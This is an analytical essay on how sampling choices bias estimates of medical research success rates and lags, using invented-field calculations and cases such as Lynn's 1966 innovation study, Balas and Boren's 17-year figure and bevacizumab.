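The cohorts of promising papers probably overstate the success rate of similar laboratory work that attracts less attention. Hackam's *Translation of Research Evidence From Animals to Humans* followed highly cited animal studies, about a third of which led to randomized trials. He concedes that these studies may have been more likely to reach patients than less cited research. Other scientists try to build on a famous result, and companies hear about it.

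Academic prominence may not be a strong advantage, though. Across the 29 Retrosight cases, Wooding and colleagues found almost no correlation between a project's rating for producing knowledge and its rating for improving health (0.12) or informing policy and products (0.13). The older cohort's 5% also comes from research that promised a cure. It does not apply to trials comparing two existing treatments, which promise much less but produce results that doctors can act on almost at once.

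In Ineichen and colleagues' study, a therapy's later history could affect whether it entered the sample. The therapies came from reviews of how well animal research carries over to humans, and the researchers suspect that such reviews are more common in fields where some treatments have already succeeded. The sample is therefore partly a backward trace, and the 5% approval rate may be too high.

The mix of diseases, by contrast, lowers the figure. Of the 281 therapies with at least ten years of follow-up, 166 were for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, and only about 1% of those gained approval. The rate was about 10% among the other 115, and 20% for cancer, although only 15 therapies were for cancer. The overall rate of 5% depends on this mix, so it may not apply to a different one.

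The causes of failure also affect how well a rate from one field applies to another. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review, points out that a therapy can miss approval because of poor commercial prospects, lack of money, manufacturing problems or a badly designed trial, even if the animal studies were right. The cause doesn't matter when estimating p in medicine, since a project that ran out of money has not paid off. But a field with no regulator and no factories will lose projects for other reasons, and could lose many more or many fewer.

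### Failures that nobody records

Research that appears in a journal has already passed one selection. Stern and Simes started from ethics approvals, so they could see what happened before publication. Of the 520 studies for which investigators returned questionnaires, 100 had never begun, 45 of them for lack of funding. Investigators had abandoned another 70, most often because they could not recruit enough patients. A cohort that starts from published papers would miss nearly all of these 170 studies, about a third of the total.

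Completed studies can also go unpublished. Investigators had submitted 78% of the studies with significant results to a journal, but only 54% of those with null results. Journals had published or accepted similar shares of the submitted studies, 87% of those with significant results and 82% of those with null results. The researchers conclude that null results go unpublished mainly because investigators don't submit them, though some may have stopped trying after earlier rejections.

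The problem extends beyond one Australian hospital. *Time to publication for results of clinical trials* (Showell, Cole and colleagues, 2024) combined 204 reports that had tracked 165,135 trials, and found that 53% of the trials had been published in full.

These losses lower the payoff probability if the start event is the beginning of a project. Suppose 60% of projects produce a paper, 5% of those papers lead to a licensed treatment, and projects without a paper never do. A new project then has a 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% chance of leading to a licensed treatment.

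Even Stern and Simes lost track of some failures, because investigators did not return questionnaires for 30% of the eligible studies, and fewer responded about older studies. Following projects forward works best if someone registers them when they start, because an analyst who reconstructs the list later depends on people's files, memories and goodwill.

Failures are hard to find outside medicine too. NCSES, the statistics agency of the US National Science Foundation, worked with the research organization SRI on case studies of innovations that failed after reaching the market. They relied mainly on press reports, because academic case studies of failed products are less common than those of successful ones. They also followed an international definition that counts a product as an innovation only once a firm launches it or starts using it, so the collection leaves out products that firms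 dropped during development. It also cannot give a failure rate, because it has no fixed starting group of projects.

### Indirect contributions

A paper that doesn't lead to the treatment it proposed can still be useful, for example by explaining how a disease works, supplying a method that others need, or showing that an approach doesn't work. Studies that follow promising papers and therapies forward mostly count such work as a failure. Ineichen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own study.

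Case studies can find some of the payoffs that these counts miss. One Canadian project in Retrosight examined damaged coronary arteries in salmon and led to work that helped show that farmed salmon is a safe source of omega-3 fats. A search for heart drugs would not find this payoff. The 29 drugs approved for a condition other than the injury studied in animals are less clearly payoffs of the injury research. Entwistle and colleagues argue that these approvals do not show that the animal tests were good predictors, and in many cases the injury research may have contributed nothing to the approval.

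Defenders of basic research regard these contributions as its main value. Vannevar Bush, who advised the US government on science during the Second World War, gave the classic argument in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which Hutchins and colleagues quote. He thought it statistically certain that useful discoveries would come from "some fraction of the undertakings in basic science", although nobody could predict the results of any one project. On this view, a success rate of 5% is acceptable. A single important drug may be worth more than the cost of a hundred projects, and p does not reflect how valuable each success is. The projects that "failed" may also have helped the one that succeeded. Comroe and Dripps linked 2,500 publications to ten treatments, and if treatments depend on that much research, most useful papers will never have a treatment of their own.

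To test whether counting clinical citations misses important discoveries, Hutchins and colleagues identified key papers behind the Nobel Prizes in medicine from 1995 to 2018. For every prize except one, at least one clinical article had cited the work directly. The exception was the prize for discovering how the body's daily clock works, which was based on four papers from 1984 with no clinical citations. They conclude that their measure does not put transformative discoveries at a disadvantage.

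The same data partly support the defenders. A 1987 paper on introducing specific gene changes in mice had 1,180 citations, but only one came from a clinical article. Scientists use genetically altered mice throughout medical research, and one clinical citation hardly reflects that. A less famous paper that made a similar contribution could easily have no clinical citations. The Nobel papers are also extreme successes, so they cannot show how often clinical citation counts miss the contributions of ordinary papers.

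The defenders are right that a 5% licensing rate is a poor measure of what basic research is worth, but none of these cohorts measures the total size of the indirect contributions, so the correction could be large or small. Including them would also usually lengthen the lag, because other researchers have to use a method or an explanation in their own projects before it reaches a patient, and that tends to take longer than developing a treatment that has already been identified. An analyst who counts indirect contributions in p must therefore measure F(t) to the same later events. A funder who wants medicine as a whole to advance can wait for these contributions, but one who needs a particular treatment within ten years will get much less from them.

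## Why do lags measured on successes come out too short or too long?

Even an analyst who only wants to know how long successful research takes can get the wrong answer from a list of successes. The lags on the list depend on when the projects started, how fast the field was growing, how far back the analyst searched and how they found the projects. The analyst can calculate the size of each error by using an invented field with known lags.

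Suppose 400 projects start every year for 40 years. One in ten eventually succeeds, so each year's group contains 40 successes. Ten of them take 5 years, ten take 15, ten take 25 and ten take 35, which makes the true mean lag 20 years. The success probability p, 10%, and the distribution of lags are the same for every year's group.

### Counting every payoff to date

At the end of year 40, an analyst lists every payoff so far. The list includes projects with a 5-year lag if they started in the first 35 years, but projects with a 35-year lag only if they started in the first five.

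| Lag | Eventual successes among 40 years of starts | Paid off by the end of year 40 | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 400 | 350 | 50 |
| 15 years | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| 25 years | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| 35 years | 400 | 50 | 350 |
| All | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

The four kinds of success occur equally often, but they appear on the list in the ratio 35:25:15:5. The mean lag on the list is therefore

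(350 × 5 + 250 × 15 + 150 × 25 + 50 × 35) / 800 = 13.75 years

Every lag on the list is correct, but the mean is more than six years too short because of right truncation. The list omits 800 projects that will pay off after year 40, and most of those are slow.

Waiting longer reduces the error only slowly, because the list still includes payoffs from the field's early decades, when only quick projects could have finished. If projects kept starting at the same rate, the mean lag of all payoffs to date would be 17.9 years after 80 years and 19.3 years after 200.

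An analyst can get a better estimate by dropping those early payoffs. From year 36 onward, each year brings ten payoffs of each kind, so the payoffs from years 36 to 40 have a mean lag of exactly 20 years. Backward tracing can therefore give the right lag distribution, but only if projects have been starting at a steady rate for longer than the longest lag. Analysts rarely know the longest lag, and few fields start projects at a steady rate.

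The error becomes much larger when someone uses the list to judge a new project. Of the 800 payoffs, 350 took less than ten years, so a new project would appear to have a 44% chance of paying off within ten years. The true chance is p × F(10) = 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%, so the estimate is 17.5 times too high. Leaving out the projects that never pay off makes it ten times too high, and truncation multiplies the error by another 1.75. Correcting only for the missing failures would give 4.4%, and correcting only for truncation would give 25%.

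Published lags for famous inventions need the same caution. *Time for a Change*, a chapter on how innovations spread, cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries that found a typical span of about 15 to 40 years from invention to innovation. The chapter also notes that most inventions are ignored, so the figure doesn't predict the lag for a new one.

At year 40, a complete list of projects makes research look less likely to pay off than it is. By then 16,000 projects have started and 800 have paid off, so the success rate to date is 5%, half the true figure. A list of only the payoffs makes research look faster than it is.

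### When the field is growing

In a growing field, most projects are young, and a young project appears on the list of payoffs only if it paid off quickly. Suppose the number of project starts doubles every decade (about 7% growth a year), while the lags and the probability of payoff stay the same.

The number of payoffs with a given lag L is then proportional to all the starts between year 0 and year 40 − L. With doubling every ten years, that total is proportional to 2^((40 − L)/10) − 1:

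| Lag | Relative number of payoffs by year 40 | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10.3 | 60% |
| 15 years | 4.7 | 27% |
| 25 years | 1.8 | 11% |
| 35 years | 0.4 | 2% |

The mean lag on the list is now about 10.6 years, roughly half the true value. Someone using the list to judge a new project would estimate a 60% chance of a payoff within ten years, which is 24 times the true chance.

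While the field keeps doubling, restricting the list to recent payoffs no longer removes the error. A payoff in year 40 with a 5-year lag comes from the large group of projects that started in year 35, while one with a 35-year lag comes from the small group that started in year 5. The payoffs in any recent year have a mean lag of about 12.3 years, and the error does not shrink as the field ages.

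In a shrinking field, by contrast, measured lags come out too long. If the number of starts has halved every decade for long enough, old projects outnumber young ones, and the successes in any one year have a mean lag of about 27.7 years. An analyst could conclude that the field's research takes unusually long, when the field just has few recent projects that could have succeeded quickly.

The same arithmetic applies to citations between scientific papers, which are easier to count than inventions. Each citation links two dated papers, so an analyst can look back from the citing papers or forward from the cited ones. Yin and Wang (2017), in *The Time Dimension of Science*, reviewed about 50 years of studies and found that researchers had used both approaches in parallel without working out how they were connected. Researchers typically found a broader spread of citation ages when they looked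 forward than when they looked back.

Using the Web of Science, a large citation index, Yin and Wang traced much of the difference between backward and forward counts to growth in the number of papers. The further back an author looks, the fewer papers there are to cite, so old references are rarer in a backward count. Growth has the opposite effect on a forward count, because later years contain more papers that could cite an old one. Papers from 1970 received almost 8% more citations in 2013 than in 2006, although they were seven years older.

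The references in papers from 1955 show how strongly the number of starts affects a backward count. References to papers published around 1919 and 1942 are unusually scarce because the world wars interrupted science. An analyst looking back from 1955 would find few citations with a gap of 13 years because scientists published so little in 1942. That shortage is almost no evidence of how often scientists use work that is 13 years old.

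The two counts agree once the analyst adjusts for growth. According to *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations, an analyst can infer the forward distribution from the backward one if it is stable over time and the analyst accounts for growth in publications and references. To make a similar adjustment in a study of research lags, researchers would need to know how many projects started each year, which a list of successes doesn't show.

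### When the search has a limit

Many backward traces search only a fixed number of years before the payoff. Suppose an analyst in the steady field takes the 200 payoffs from years 36 to 40, whose mean lag is the correct 20 years, and searches for their origins up to 20 years back. The search finds the origins of the 50 projects with 5-year lags and the 50 with 15-year lags, so the measured mean lag is 10 years. The other 100 payoffs appear to have no origin in research.

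In practice, an analyst would often treat some later piece of work as the origin of these slow projects. But no recorded lag can exceed 20 years, so the mean would be at most (5 + 15 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15 years, even if every slow project had a substitute origin right at the limit. Project Hindsight's window of about 20 years restricted its lags in this way.

A look-back limit can be sensible for purposes other than measuring lags. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, estimated society's return from academic research, and counted only products and processes based on recent research. He knew that a great many innovations rest on older science, but left it out because its effects are hard to measure, benefits that arrive decades later are worth little today after discounting, and old science may be a poor guide to the present. He noted that the omission tends to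 make his estimated return too low. That makes it a cautious choice for arguing that research is worth its cost, but not for estimating how long research takes, because it removes the longest lags.

Some limits on how far back an analyst can look are calendar dates rather than a fixed number of years. In a database of papers that begins in 1980, a payoff from 1990 can have a measured lag of at most ten years, while one from 2020 can have a lag of up to 40. Lags will therefore seem to lengthen over time even if the true lags are constant.

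### When the sample comes from projects in progress

Length bias makes lags come out too long. Suppose that at the end of year 40 the analyst lists every project under way in the steady field, and years later calculates the mean lag of those that paid off. A 35-year project is on the list if it started at any time in the 35 years before the list was made, but a 5-year project is on it only if it started in the last five of those years.

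The list therefore contains the 800 eventual successes in the last column of the first table, in the ratio 5:15:25:35, and their mean lag is

(50 × 5 + 150 × 15 + 250 × 25 + 350 × 35) / 800 = 26.25 years

These are the projects missing from the list of payoffs to date. Each list has 800 projects, so their means of 13.75 and 26.25 average to the true mean of 20.

When a process has been steady for longer than its longest lag, length bias raises the mean lag by the variance divided by the true mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here (15² + 5² + 5² + 15²) / 4 = 125, so the biased mean is 20 + 125/20 = 26.25 years. If every project took exactly 20 years, the variance would be zero and so would the bias. Growth reduces the bias because a growing field has many recent starts, including quick projects. If starts double every decade, the projects in progress at year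 40 that later succeed have a mean lag of 23.8 years.

Sampling projects in progress can also distort estimates of the payoff probability. In the steady field, 360 projects a year never pay off. If researchers abandon each of these after five years, 1,800 are in progress at any time, alongside the 800 eventual successes. The analyst would find that 31% of the listed projects eventually pay off, about three times the true rate, because most failures start and end between visits. If researchers instead worked on the failures for 20 years on average, the share would be the correct 10%.

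An analyst avoids length bias by selecting projects by start date. Project Retrosight did this by listing grants awarded between 1989 and 1993. A list of grants running on a particular day in 1991 would have contained too many long ones. The risk is greatest when someone picks case studies from well-known current programs, because programs that have run longer have had more time to become well known.

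### How constant lags can seem to shrink

To see whether lags are getting shorter, an analyst can sort past successes by date and compare the average lags. In the invented field, the result depends entirely on whether the analyst uses the start date or the payoff date. The table sorts the same 800 payoffs both ways, by decade.

| Decade | Mean lag of projects that started in it | Mean lag of projects that paid off in it |
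|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 17.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Years 11–20 | 13.0 years | 8.3 years |
| Years 21–30 | 8.3 years | 13.0 years |
| Years 31–40 | 5.0 years | 17.9 years |

Sorting projects by start date makes research seem to have become more than three times as fast, even though the mean lag will eventually be 20 years for projects started in any decade. Projects from the first decade have had at least 30 years to pay off, so nearly all their successes are included. Projects from the last decade have had at most ten years, so only those with 5-year lags can appear.

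Sorting by payoff date makes research seem to slow down by the same amount. In the field's first decade, only research with a 5-year lag has had time to pay off. After 35 years this effect disappears, and the mean lag stays at 20 years if new research keeps starting at a steady rate.

Grouping projects by payoff date can still make lags appear to shorten when they haven't, if the field's growth speeds up. Suppose a field has started the same number of projects each year for a very long time, and then that number begins to double every decade. The mean lag of each year's payoffs falls from 20 years when growth begins to 15.3 after 20 years of growth and 12.3 after 35. This happens because quick projects from the expanded field pay off first, while the slow payoffs still come from the years when the field was small.

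For real inventions too, the average lag in each period depends on whether they are sorted by date of conception or realization. *How Is Science Done?* lists both years for 18 successful innovations, from photography (1782 to 1838) to making drugs with recombinant DNA (1972 to 1982). Sorted by conception, the mean lags are 28.7 years for ideas from before 1900, 25.0 for 1900–19, 19.4 for 1920–39 and 6.6 for 1940 onward. Sorted by realization, the means are 24.5 years before 1920, 21.3 for 1920–39, 17.5 for 1940–60 and 9.0 after that.

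The trend is weaker when innovations are grouped by date of realization, and it rests on very few cases. Without photography, which took 56 years, the mean for innovations realized before 1920 drops from 24.5 to 14.0 years, below the means for the next two periods. The mean for the years after 1960 comes from just two innovations. Truncation probably doesn't explain the whole trend, however. An idea from 1950 could have taken 32 years and still reached the market by 1982, the latest date on the list, yet none of the five ideas from 1940 onward took more than ten years. Whoever compiled the list may have preferred recent inventions with quick, memorable histories, or recent inventions may really have arrived faster.

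### Frank Lynn's figures for American innovations

One of the more influential claims that lags were shrinking comes from Frank Lynn's study of 20 major innovations for the US National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published the results in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Lynn divided each innovation's history into two stages. Incubation ran from the basic discovery and proof of technical feasibility to the start of commercial development. Commercial development ran from there until the product or process came onto the market.

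| Period | Mean incubation | Mean commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–44 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–64 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

Lynn concluded that every step had accelerated. The total fell by 23 years, 21 of them in incubation. Commercial development became slightly longer before it became shorter.

The Commission does not state which date Lynn used to sort the innovations, but its figures rule out the date of discovery. If he had used that date, truncation alone could have produced the decline. All 20 innovations began commercial development between 1885 and 1950, so a discovery made in 1945 or later could have had an incubation of about five years at most. The mean for the last period is nine years. Lynn must therefore have sorted by a later date, either the start of commercial development, when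 incubation ends, or the arrival on the market.

This counts in his favor, because sorting by end date does not produce the false acceleration that sorting by start date does, and in a young field it produces a false slowdown. Truncation should also have little effect on the commercial development stage, because even an innovation that entered that stage in 1950 had about 15 years to reach the market before the Commission reported.

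Growth is a better candidate, since research expanded over the period and lags sorted by end date get shorter when growth accelerates. But incubation fell by 70%, and in the invented field a change from steady starts to doubling every decade shortens the mean lag by only 38%. A 70% fall there would require starts to grow more than tenfold every decade. Lynn's innovations may have had a wider spread of lags than the invented field, in which case less growth would be enough, but growth alone is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

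The postwar innovations may also have come from newer fields. A product can't have a 30-year incubation if the discovery behind it is ten years old. If half the postwar innovations came from a field in its first decade, with a mean lag of 5 years, and half from an old field with a mean of 20, the combined mean would be 12.5 years even if lags hadn't changed in either field. Whether this happened depends on which innovations Lynn chose.

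Changes in the kind of innovation could account for another part of the decline. Lynn found a mean incubation of 13 years for consumer products and 28 for industrial ones, and of 12 years for innovations with federal funding and 24 for those with private funding. If all the early innovations had been industrial and all the late ones consumer products, that shift would explain 15 of the 21 years, even with no change within either category. A shift toward federal funding could explain at most 12. Both shifts together could explain more, but the published averages don't show how the categories overlapped.

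Lynn's 20 innovations are split into three periods, or about seven per period. In a group that size, replacing one 9-year incubation with a 44-year one raises the mean from 9 years to 14. The innovations in the last group also had to look "major" within about 15 years of entering commercial development. This favors innovations that spread quickly, which may also have had short incubations.

The Commission wrote that no small number of case studies could be conclusive, and it did not endorse the findings of any of the studies that experts had prepared for it. But it thought Lynn's results fitted the productivity figures. Output per hour of work in the private economy grew by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by about 3.2% a year between 1947 and 1965. These figures support Lynn's results only weakly, because productivity would also rise if companies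 did more research with the same lags, or if workers had better education and equipment, as the Commission pointed out.

In another study for the same commission, Edwin Mansfield examined 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for them to spread faster than in the past. He measured how quickly firms copied an innovation once it existed, while Lynn measured incubation, so their results are compatible. They suggest that one stage can speed up while another hardly changes.

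Other collections from the same era suggest that nine years may not be a typical lag. Klein's *From Invention to Commercialization* (1977) drew on earlier case histories of major twentieth-century innovations. Fewer than half of 20 chemical innovations took less than ten years from conception to innovation, and most of 27 electrical and mechanical ones took more than ten. Klein's counts pool the whole century, so they can't be used to test whether lags were falling. They are compatible with Lynn's total of 14 years for the postwar period, which is the better figure for the time from discovery to market.

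Lynn's figures are therefore reasonable evidence that incubation became shorter for the kind of innovation he studied, but poor evidence of how much shorter. We can't tell from them whether a given discovery had become more likely to lead to a product.

### What would show a real shortening

Glenbrook's *Technology Adoption* quotes the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found that countries had adopted technologies an average of 47 years after their invention, and that over two centuries newer technologies had spread faster than old ones. If the averages covered only countries that had already adopted each technology, recent technologies would look fast because their slowest adopters would be missing, as in the last decade of the invented field. To show that adoption has sped up, an analysis has to account for the countries that have not adopted yet.

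The most direct test is to follow complete groups of projects from different start dates for the same length of time. In the invented field, 4,000 projects start in each decade, and 100 of them pay off within ten years. The ten-year success rate is 2.5% for each of the first three decades, so the false acceleration disappears. The last decade has to wait, because most of its projects have not yet had ten years. (Statistical methods for unfinished projects can use some of this incomplete information.)

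If the ten-year rate rises from one group to the next, research has become more useful to someone with a ten-year deadline, but not necessarily faster. Suppose that 5% of a later group pays off within ten years and 10% within 20, twice the earlier rates at both points. The payoff probability may have doubled to 20% while the lags stayed the same, or every lag may have halved, to 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 years, while that probability stayed at 10%. An analyst who checks only at ten and 20 years cannot tell the two apart. The difference becomes clear after year 20, when total payoffs continue rising to 20% in the first case and stay at 10% in the second.

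Lags can be compared across groups only if the start event, end event, and kind of project stay the same. A shift from industrial machinery to consumer goods can shorten the average lag for a whole economy even if neither kind of project gets faster. The strongest evidence of shorter lags would be a higher share of early successes within each type of technology, in groups chosen without knowing the results. Late successes would then become less frequent, because projects that would once have taken decades would have finished sooner.

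If an analyst has records only of successes, grouping projects by the year they succeeded is safer than grouping them by the year they started, but it still requires knowing how many projects started each year. A fall in the mean lag is persuasive evidence that lags have shortened if the number of starts was steady for longer than the longest plausible lag. It is much less persuasive in a field that has recently grown, because growth alone shortens the average.

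The table shows the result of each sampling rule in the invented field, where the true mean lag is always 20 years. "Recent payoffs" are those from a single late year, after the field has run longer than its longest lag.

| Sampling rule | Measured mean lag | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| All projects from the start, followed until every payoff has occurred | 20 years | None |
| All payoffs to date, steady starts | 13.75 years | Too short |
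| All payoffs to date, starts doubling every decade | 10.6 years | Too short |
| Recent payoffs, steady starts | 20 years | None |
| Recent payoffs, starts doubling every decade | 12.3 years | Too short |
| Recent payoffs, starts halving every decade | 27.7 years | Too long |
| Recent payoffs, steady starts, 20-year look-back limit | 10 years | Too short |
| Projects in progress that later pay off, steady starts | 26.25 years | Too long |
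| Payoffs to date, sorted by decade of start | 17.9, 13.0, 8.3 and 5.0 years | Too short, with false acceleration |
| Payoffs to date, sorted by decade of payoff in a new field | 5.0, 8.3, 13.0 and 17.9 years | Too short, with false slowing |

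## How much do the chosen start and end dates change the answer?

In February 2004 the FDA approved bevacizumab, which stops tumors from growing new blood vessels, for colon cancer. The research lag was about 33 years if counted from 1971, when the surgeon Judah Folkman proposed attacking tumors this way. Waters and Prasad, who matched "highly promising" cancer articles to later treatments, paired the same approval with a 2003 article and got a lag of 0.4 years. Both calculations are correct, but the choice of start date makes the first lag about 80 times as long as the second.

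The 2003 article can't have started the development of bevacizumab, which was nearly finished by then. Judging by its title, it is about how angiostatin, a different substance that blocks blood vessel growth, interferes with healing in the colon. Folkman's 1971 paper is a much better start event for measuring how long a new strategy takes to produce a drug, but it isn't a clean beginning. The cancer surgeon David Gorski notes on Science-Based Medicine that scientists had suspected decades earlier that tumors need new blood vessels. Folkman was the first to explicitly propose treating cancer by targeting them.

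Bevacizumab appears again in Waters and Prasad's list with a lag of 6.6 years. This lag runs from a 2007 article on immunotherapy for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs, to the drug's adoption for that disease in 2013. One drug can therefore have a lag of 0.4, 6.6 or 33 years.

### Studies that measure different things

Morris, Wooding and Grant looked for every paper that put a number on lags in health research, and found 23. Few were comparable, because they used different start and end events. These are some of the lags in their 2011 review:

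| Subject | Start event | End event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS trials | Registration of the trial | Publication | 5.5 years |
| Treatments for heart attacks | Publication of a trial | Recommendation by experts | 6 to 13 years |
| Drugs | Start of clinical testing | US marketing approval | 7.5 years |
| Research cited in UK guidelines | Publication | Guideline | 8 years (range 0 to 49) |
| Drugs | Chemical synthesis | US marketing approval | 11.5 years |
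| Drugs | Enabling scientific research | Arrival on the market | 28 years (range 11 to 67) |

The three drug studies measure the lag to nearly the same end point, since a company can sell a drug soon after the regulator approves it. They cover different sets of drugs, but much of the gap between 7.5 and 28 years comes from their different start events.

The Office of Health Economics' *Literature review on time lags in areas relevant to the private sector* (2015) found the same problem in nine more studies of drug development. Six started from a point in the drug's own development, such as a patent or the first animal tests, and their average lag was 10.5 years. The two that went back to basic public research averaged 22.5 years. Estimates varied most when they started from academic or public research, because analysts can define that starting point in many ways. Analysts seem to prefer dates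 that are easy to find in public databases.

Studies that use the same start and end events could still get quite different averages if they cover different mixes of drugs. Hanney and colleagues cite an analysis that measured every drug from patent filing to launch. The mean was 8.5 years for drugs against infections and 15 years for drugs that act on the immune system.

### Where the 17 years come from

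Three of the studies in the 2011 review produced a figure of 17 years, but the figure means something different in each. Grant, Green and Mason traced four generations of citations behind five advances in newborn care. The four generations spanned 13 to 21 years, and for three of the five advances they spanned 17. In Wratschko's book on the drug industry, 17 years is the upper end of the range for the time from drug discovery to commercialization, and the average is 12.

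The third and most widely cited figure, 17 years, comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000). Balas and Boren added up stages from separate studies, such as the delay between a paper's acceptance and its publication, and included their own estimate of how long doctors take to adopt a proven procedure. They did not follow any treatment through all 17 years.

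Balas and Boren based that estimate on nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye exams for people with diabetes. They divided each procedure's current rate of use by the number of years since its landmark trial. The average increase was 3.2 percentage points a year, so a procedure starting from zero would take 50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years to reach half of the people who should receive it. Other studies suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to get into reviews, papers and textbooks. Balas and Boren subtracted this from 15.6 and assigned the remaining 9.3 years to the final stage, from textbook to practice. That leaves about 1.4 of the 17 years for everything before publication.

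Most of the total therefore depends on using 50% as the threshold. The same method would give about 9 years (7.8 + 1.4) if the end event were use by 25% of eligible patients, and about 25 years (23.4 + 1.4) if it were use by 75%. Balas and Boren ask whether 50% is an acceptable definition of success.

Balas and Boren's figure of 15.6 years also depends on averaging the procedures' yearly gains rather than their times to reach 50%. Suppose one procedure gains 5 points a year and another gains 1. They reach 50% after 10 and 50 years, an average of 30 years, but dividing 50 by their average gain of 3 points a year gives only 16.7 years. Based on the dates of the sources that Balas and Boren cite, the nine procedures would each take between about 8 and 45 years to reach 50%, with a mean of about 20 years.

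With only nine procedures, changing a single start date affects the result. Balas and Boren date the landmark trial for diabetic foot care to 1993, but the paper they cite for it appeared in 1989. Using 1989 would add about a year to the 15.6-year figure.

Morris and colleagues criticize the total for a different reason. One of the studies behind it gave a range of 6 to 13 years for a middle stage, and they calculate that this range would put the total between 17 and 23 years. That would be right if Balas and Boren had measured the final stage separately, but they found it by subtraction, so a longer middle stage makes the final stage shorter. If the middle stage took 13 years, the final stage would take only 2.6, and the total would still be 17.

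Later writers have changed the events used to measure the lag as well as the number of years. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (National Academies Press, 2001), a report on American health care, cites Balas and Boren for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of better treatments and their use in routine care. But Balas and Boren's method starts counting at the landmark trial, which usually comes long after a treatment is discovered. For a drug like bevacizumab, it would leave out almost all of the 33 years after Folkman's proposal. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (2025) argues that Balas and Boren's paper doesn't support a single figure, because the time varies with the specialty, the setting and the chosen benchmark.

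It may not be entirely a coincidence that several studies found an average lag of 17 years. Morris and colleagues suggest that citation indexes, other records and people's memories limit how long a lag analysts can measure. If every study misses the longest lags, averages from quite different studies will tend to be similar.

### When stages can be added

Adding stages is valid in itself, because the mean of a total is always the sum of the means of its parts, even if projects that are slow at one stage also tend to be slow at the next. For example, the Office of Health Economics reports DiMasi and Grabowski's average times for biological drugs as 19.5, 29.3 and 32.9 months for the three phases of clinical trials and 16 months for regulatory review. These add up to 97.7 months, or 8.1 years, which is also their figure for the whole process.

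Adding the mean lengths of the stages gives the right total only if each stage begins where the last one ended and all the means describe the same projects. The second condition is easy to violate when some projects fail along the way. Suppose the first phase takes one year for compounds that fail and three years for those that continue, and half of them continue. The mean for all compounds is two years, but every compound that reached the market spent three years in that phase. An analyst who adds the two-year mean to the means for later stages, which only the continuing compounds entered, will get a total that is a year too short.

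Medians generally can't be added, even when they come from the same projects. Suppose a project has two stages, each of which independently takes 1, 2 or 12 years with equal probability. The median of each stage is 2 years, so the sum of the medians is 4. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 years, and their median is 13 because five of the nine include a 12-year stage. Means can be added, so the mean of 5 years for each stage gives the correct mean total of 10.

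If instead each project took as long in the second stage as in the first, the totals would be 2, 4 and 24 years. The median total would then be 4 years, the same as the sum of the two stage medians. To calculate a median total, an analyst therefore needs to know which durations belong to the same project, and a collection of separate studies can't provide that.

Analysts still estimate lags by adding up separate stages because few data sets cover them all. *Evaluating cancer research impact* describes a British estimate of 15 years from funding cancer research to its impact. The researchers used citations in clinical guidelines to estimate an average of 8 years from publication to a change in practice, then added 7 years for the time from funding to publication. This is reasonable if the 7 years apply to the kind of research that guidelines cite. If such research takes unusually long to complete,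 perhaps because it includes large trials, the total will be too short.

### Treatments chosen for a famous paper

In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, a 2008 study in *Science*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues measured the time between two events instead of adding stages. They chose 32 treatments and preventive measures, each claimed to be effective in at least one study from 1990 to 2004 with at least 1,000 citations. The start event was the earliest journal article on preparing, isolating or synthesizing the substance, or the earliest patent if that came first. The end event was the first highly cited study.

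According to the passages that Gorski quotes, the median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. The researchers then moved the start back to the first description of any agent in the same wider class, which covers agents with similar characteristics that work in a similar way. Early work often uses a different member of the class from the one that becomes famous. This raised the median only slightly, to 27 years, but it raised the lower end of the middle half from 14 to 21, a large change for the treatments that had seemed quick.

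For highly cited claims about treatments, the median lag was 44 years if later studies had contradicted the claim or found it exaggerated, and 17 years if other studies had replicated it or not challenged it. The researchers cite flavonoids, vitamin E and estrogens, which had been available for many decades before studies in the 1990s claimed implausibly large survival benefits.

These long lags are poor measures of how long research takes to succeed. The chemists who first isolated vitamin E were not trying to prevent heart disease, and the claim that ended the lag was later contradicted. If the payoff is supposed to be an effective treatment, 17 years summarizes this sample better than 24. Even the 17-year figure may rest partly on false claims that nobody had yet challenged.

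*The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on research ethics, objects that selecting treatments by a threshold of 1,000 citations favors high-profile and common diseases. The sample excluded bone marrow transplants, gene tests, recombinant proteins and every important monoclonal antibody for cancer, including bevacizumab. Many of these came from fairly new technologies, so leaving them out may have made the median lag longer. But a useful treatment for a rare disease might take decades to develop and never attract 1,000 citations, and leaving out such cases would make the median shorter. The direction of the overall error is unclear, but the 24-year median applies only to famous claims about treatments rather than to treatments in general.

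### Choosing a start in hindsight

Almost any start event builds on something earlier. Folkman relied on earlier ideas about how tumors grow, which in turn relied on observations of blood vessels. An analyst who knows that bevacizumab succeeded can follow this chain back as far as the records go, and each step makes the lag longer. There is no natural place to stop, so two careful analysts can disagree about the lag by decades without either making an error.

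The problem is worse for drugs that come from a long line of research. The Office of Health Economics describes how Cockburn and Henderson dated the "key enabling discovery" for a set of drugs. For drugs found by screening many compounds, they used the first sign of activity in a screen. For drugs designed to act on a known mechanism, they used the first clear description of that mechanism. For drugs whose research built on older classes of drugs, the date was only "broadly indicative". The median lag across all the drugs was 19 years and the mean was 24.4, with a range of 7 to 67.

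Hanney and colleagues, who dated amlodipine from its synthesis, use a narrower rule, counting from when someone defines a specific intervention and selects it for testing. By this rule, the antipsychotic olanzapine took 20 years to reach implementation in the UK. Their fuller history of the drug begins with earlier research and covers 28 years.

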